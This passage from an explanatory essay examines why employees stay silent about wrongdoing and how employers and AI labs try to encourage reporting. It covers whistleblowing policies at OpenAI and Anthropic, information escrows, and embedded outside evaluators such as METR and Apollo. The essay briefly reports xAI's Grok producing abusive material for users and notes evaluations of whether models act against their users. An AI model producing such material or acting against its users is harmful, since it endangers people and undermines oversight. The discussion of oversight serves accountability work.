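The last difference matters most for the argument about mission. A researcher who worries about helping a reckless rival can sign a letter asking every lab to slow down, because her own lab would not fall behind. The same worry could stop her from exposing the failed test. More than 1,300 signatures are therefore consistent with both views of how a mission affects silence.

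Letters could still lead to more reports. A researcher who thinks she is the only one worried may learn from the list of signatories that others on her team share her view, and then she knows whom she can ask about the failed test. But someone who has signed may feel she has already done her part.

Specific allegations do reach the public, but often anonymously. AIWI has published 22 cases of people who raised concerns about AI and big technology companies. Six are named, and all six tried internal channels first. The other 16 cases involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists, mostly between March 2025 and February 2026. Some said OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. More than 30 current and former workers who labeled data for xAI reported that its Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request.

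The contrast with "Pacing the Frontier" suggests that people are more willing to put their names to a policy opinion than to an accusation against their employer. The data workers also had far less bargaining power than the elite researchers Curi describes, which gave them another reason to stay anonymous. But people who speak anonymously may still be identified later. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had access to the leaked information.

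AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces public disclosure, but its cases are a weak basis for that comparison. It selected them from more than 70 it had reviewed, using public sources, and did not ask the companies to confirm them. The six named cases developed over many years, while journalists may identify anonymous sources later or never. AIWI also reports that each of the six led to some change at the company. Cases that change nothing are less likely to become well known, so these six are not a reliable guide to a future whistleblower's chance of success.

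These public cases cannot show how many people stayed silent. Suppose ten employees at each of two labs report hidden safety tests, but 12 people knew about such tests at the first lab and 200 knew at the second. The public sees ten whistleblowers at each lab, although the reporting rate is 83 percent at the first and only 5 percent at the second. To tell these labs apart, researchers would have to survey employees about whether they had seen a specific serious problem and whether they had told anyone who could act on it. To learn how mission and friendship affected silence, they would also have to ask how committed employees were to the lab's mission and how close they were to the people involved.

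## What reduces silence besides legal protection

Employers can influence things that the law hardly can, such as whether anyone answers a report and how colleagues treat the person who made it. Each practice in the table addresses a particular reason for silence, so an employer that picks the wrong one may see no change. For example, a safer hotline will not persuade employees to report wrongdoing if they are sure that nobody acts on reports.

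| Reason for silence | Practice | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Anonymous two-way channel, discipline for people who retaliate | The chance that someone identifies or punishes the reporter |
| Futility belief | Deadlines, feedback, published outcomes | What employees know about earlier reports |
| Waiting for others | Information escrow | The risk of being the only one to report |
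| Divided loyalty | Duty to report, leaders who thank dissenters | Whether a report looks like a betrayal |

### Anonymous channels and checks for retaliation

An ordinary hotline lets an employee leave a message without her name, but the investigator then has no way to ask her anything. A two-way channel solves this in four steps:

1. She describes the problem on a website, preferably from her own computer.
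2. The website gives her a case number and a password instead of asking who she is.
3. The investigator posts questions in the case file.
4. She logs in to answer them, and later to read what the company did.

In NAVEX's data, many anonymous reporters never reach the last step of the reporting process. Telling them on the day they file a report when to log in again might help more of them reach it.

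An anonymous reporting channel hides an employee's name, but if only three people knew about a failed safety test, her manager has just three people to suspect. Employees may also doubt the channel itself. A nervous employee would skip training on internal whistleblowing if her manager would find out that she went. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, mentions a former insider who said that managers automatically learned which of their staff had attended such training.

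Because anonymity can fail, employees also need to see that people who retaliate are punished. An employer can act sooner than a court. If a manager excludes an accountant from a planning meeting because she reported wrongdoing, the employer can tell him to include her again without the proof of motive a court would need.

In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI defines retaliation broadly enough to include deliberately isolating someone, and threatens dismissal for it. OpenAI may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after some investigations, including those into harassment and retaliation, to ask whether anything has happened. Earlier ECI research found that retaliation usually continued for a year or longer, so a single check could miss much of it. The definition also excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who gave a bad appraisal in retaliation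 could describe it that way.

### Deadlines, feedback and published outcomes

The hospital clerk who ignored a supplier's false bills had watched two colleagues complain without result. Feedback would have told those colleagues what the hospital did about their complaints, but she would not have seen it. An employer has to publish the outcomes of reports to change the minds of people who have never made one.

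Deadlines for replying help an employee who has reported misconduct interpret a delay. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to send an update within 30. If nothing arrives by then, the employee knows something has gone wrong and can complain. Without a deadline, she cannot tell a slow investigation from an abandoned one. A deadline for finishing the investigation would be riskier, because investigators might close difficult cases to meet it.

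AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they received and resolved, what they corrected, how many of the people who reported complained of retaliation, and how many of them later left. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. The numbers need context because a low number of reports can mean either that there was little wrongdoing or that staff were afraid to report it. A small company may also have so few cases that any summary identifies the people involved.

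Publishing the outcomes of reports could backfire at an employer that substantiates 8 percent of allegations, because staff would learn that their pessimism was justified. Federal employees said it mattered to them that wrongdoing be corrected, but their answers do not show that publishing corrections leads more people to report.

### Information escrows

In 2012, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed information escrows for people who would report a problem only if somebody else did too. An escrow is a neutral party that holds a report and releases it only on a condition set in advance. It would work like this for the chemists whose supervisor repeats failed purity tests:

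1. One chemist writes a dated account, names the supervisor and asks the escrow to hold it until someone else reports the same practice.
2. The escrow keeps the account sealed, and the company learns nothing.
3. Months later, another chemist files his own account without knowing about hers.
4. The escrow compares the accounts and finds that they describe the same problem.
5. It sends both to an investigator, who now has two independent witnesses.

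The chemist who files first risks little, because nobody at the company sees her account unless another chemist also files one. She also has less reason to wait for a colleague to go first, since one account alone is not released. Once both accounts are released, the supervisor cannot dismiss the complaint as one person's grudge, and the filing dates show that neither chemist copied the other after the complaint became known.

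Whether an escrow reveals more problems than open reporting depends on how many people know about each problem. Suppose each witness has a 5 percent chance of reporting openly but a 20 percent chance of filing with an escrow that needs two witnesses' accounts before it releases them.

| Witnesses | Chance of at least one open report | Chance that the escrow releases the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
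| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 62% |

With three witnesses, the escrow does worse if people use it instead of reporting openly. Offering both options would avoid some of that loss, but a witness who would have reported openly may choose the escrow because it is safer.

Escrows also suit some kinds of wrongdoing better than others. Ayres and Unkovic had sexual harassment particularly in mind, where two accounts match if they name the same man. Two engineers may describe the same flaw in an AI model differently, so the escrow would need technical staff to recognize the match. Holding an account is harmful if the danger is urgent, so the chemist might set a date after which the escrow releases hers even without a match. Until then, she may have no legal protection, because nobody with the power to act has received a disclosure.

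### A duty to report and thanks for dissent

A duty to report makes reporting look less like a personal choice to colleagues. The engineer whose friend invented the arsenic results can tell him that the charity's rules required her to report them. The duty also makes reporting her responsibility, so she is less likely to assume that someone else will do it.

A duty to report gives employees who hesitate a new reason to keep quiet. After a year of silence, an employee would have to admit breaking the rule in order to report the wrongdoing. An employer could reduce this problem by promising not to punish late reports. Even a clear duty leaves some people silent, as the survey of physicians showed.

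When leaders publicly thank people who disagree with them, staff learn that the organization counts dissent as loyalty. The thanks are more convincing when the dissent cost the organization money, as when an executive praises an engineer for delaying a product launch. Few federal employees said that recognition from management would be a very important reason to report wrongdoing, but they were asked about recognition for themselves, and public thanks mostly influence the other employees who see them.

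Public thanks can also expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous, so a leader may have to thank "whoever reported this". Staff will compare the praise with how the organization treats the person afterwards, and if the engineer loses her job six months later, they will probably remember that instead.

### Ethics programs, culture and internal reports

The best-known figures on how much employers can reduce silence come from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's 2023 survey, which compared groups of US employees.

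| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Partly developed ethics program, compared with an underdeveloped one | Witnesses were 172% more likely to report |
| Strong ethical culture, compared with a weak one | Witnesses were 54% more likely to report |
| Discipline when an investigation confirms a violation | 34% less retaliation |

If the first figure compares reporting rates, the rate with a partly developed program was 2.72 times the rate with an underdeveloped one, for example 68 percent instead of 25 percent. The rate with an underdeveloped program could then have been at most about 37 percent, because anything higher would put the rate with a partly developed program above 100 percent.

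An ethics program here consists of seven elements, including written standards, training, a reporting line and discipline. Judging employees on their ethical conduct was the element most closely tied to reporting, and an advice line and an ethics office also ranked high. An advice line lets employees ask whether something is wrong before they accuse anybody, which should help those who fear looking foolish.

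An employer that builds such a program should not expect its reporting rate to nearly triple. ECI surveyed each employee once, asking about both the program and her own behavior. Someone who reported a theft and got a helpful answer will think well of the program, and someone who never reported may not know that the advice line exists. The program could therefore affect reporting, but reporting would also affect how employees rate the program. Large companies in regulated industries may also have developed programs and staff who are used to reporting for other reasons.

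Strong and weak cultures are also hard to compare because only 18 percent of employees in strong cultures had seen misconduct, against 87 percent in weak ones. The few cases in strong cultures may have been unusually clear, or the wrongdoers unusually isolated, which would make reporting easier. That 18 percent also amounts to only about 80 witnesses, since about 16 percent of the 2,845 employees described a strong culture.

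A strong culture could leave fewer silent witnesses even if it made nobody more willing to report, because fewer employees would see misconduct. Suppose half of witnesses report in both kinds of company. Out of every 100 employees, 44 would be silent witnesses in a weak culture and 9 in a strong one. If the reporting rate in the strong culture were 54 percent higher, at 77 percent instead of 50, the 9 would fall to 4. Like the gap in reporting, though, the gap in observed misconduct doesn't prove that culture is the cause, because employees who see a lot of wrongdoing will naturally call the culture weak.

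The 34 percent figure refers to discipline for the original violation, not for retaliation. Such discipline may reduce retaliation directly, because a dismissed manager cannot give the reporter dull assignments. But companies that discipline wrongdoers may also have fairer managers, who would not have retaliated anyway.

Stubben and Welch (2020) used company records instead of employees' answers. According to AIWI, they analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more internal reports faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller.

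Stubben and Welch's finding suggests that a large number of internal reports can be a sign of a healthy company. If reports mainly reflected wrongdoing, companies with more of them should have had more legal trouble, not less. But the finding does not establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since good managers may both encourage reports and avoid breaking the law. Some companies may also use internal reports to settle matters quietly before a regulator hears of them, which would reduce fines without necessarily protecting the public.

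### The policies that AI labs have published

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the public row over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own more than a year later. In November 2025, Anthropic still had no public policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), though it had named its three main channels for safety concerns and said it would soon share more.

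| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct of all kinds and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who can report | Staff, interns, contractors and others who work for it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and evaluators |
| Anonymous channel | Yes | Yes, run on NAVEX's software |
| Who handles reports | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer |

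The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's plan for managing dangerous capabilities in its models. AIWI points out that the published document is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished rules.

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral do not appear to have published their whistleblowing policies by early December 2026. An undated comparison by AIWI found that they disclosed little beyond the existence of a policy, and that no lab published outcomes. It also reports that Google ranked in the bottom three in an evaluation in the Netherlands of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems. One AI company, which Karl Koch would not name to Transformer, responded to the campaign for publishing these policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

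In its policy, OpenAI promises fact-finding, a conclusion and the 30-day update for reports of misconduct. For AI safety concerns, it sets no deadline and says the review is not a formal investigation but a check that the right people made the decision with enough information. An engineer who thinks a model's safeguards are too weak may therefore learn only that senior staff considered the matter and disagreed with her. OpenAI has a reason for the difference, since many safety questions are matters of judgment on which informed people disagree, but the policy gives the weaker process to the employees who most doubt their managers' judgment.

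A hidden safety test is misconduct if someone intentionally broke OpenAI's safety rules, but a safety concern if the Compliance team sees only a gap in testing. The engineer does not control which category applies, though SB 53 separately entitles some people who report problems to monthly updates.

Transformer criticized the earlier version because reports went through the legal team, which would also defend the company against them. The January 2026 version puts Compliance in charge and allows it to take safety concerns to a committee of the board. If Compliance answers to the company's top lawyer, part of the conflict of interest remains.

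OpenAI promises not to punish employees who go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress, and they do not have to tell the company first. Its examples of outside authorities do not include journalists or private safety organizations. The same document lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An employee who asks a friend at a safety organization for a second opinion could therefore break the rules while trying to follow them. The dismissals of three OpenAI safety researchers have made this risk more apparent.

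A published policy also may not bind the company. AIWI interprets internal policies as creating enforceable rights only if they say so and the employment contract does not cancel those rights. AIWI also warns that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers brought over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases. That figure only weakly supports the warning, because most people who report wrongdoing do so internally, as the federal employees did.

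### Outside evaluators inside the labs

All these practices still depend on an employee deciding to speak. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices, and these evaluators could reveal a hidden safety test even if no employee reports it.

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes.

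Several of the reasons employees stay silent don't apply to evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, so they would have no unvested shares to forfeit. Their job is to look for problems, so finding one isn't disloyal. An employee can also suggest which test results they should read, which is less risky than reporting the wrongdoing herself.

Suppose five employees know about a hidden test and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 41 percent. If evaluators independently have a 40 percent chance of finding the test, the chance that it comes out rises to 65 percent. But employees might start to rely on the evaluators to find hidden tests. If that halved each employee's chance of reporting, the chance that the test comes out would be 54 percent, still higher than with no evaluators. If employees stopped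 reporting altogether, it would be 40 percent, slightly lower than with no evaluators.

OpenAI's Sam Altman had also promised employee-level access in September. On November 16, the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

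| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to agreed subjects | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and restricts the use of what employees say | OpenAI can request redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally |

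On November 5, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it said so.

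The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but that protects the public only if the committee acts on them.

The rule on employees' statements bears most directly on silence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo about a hidden test, Apollo has to find the test itself before publishing, unless OpenAI confirms it. The rule guards against rumor, but it makes access to records crucial. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly too far for Apollo to determine whether models can act against their users.

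Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain these limits publicly. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers at least know that something is missing.

Evaluators may also have reasons for silence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, as does an employee who wants to keep her job. Having several evaluators at each lab would reduce the influence of any one relationship, and a law requiring labs to give evaluators access would remove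 the need for an invitation.
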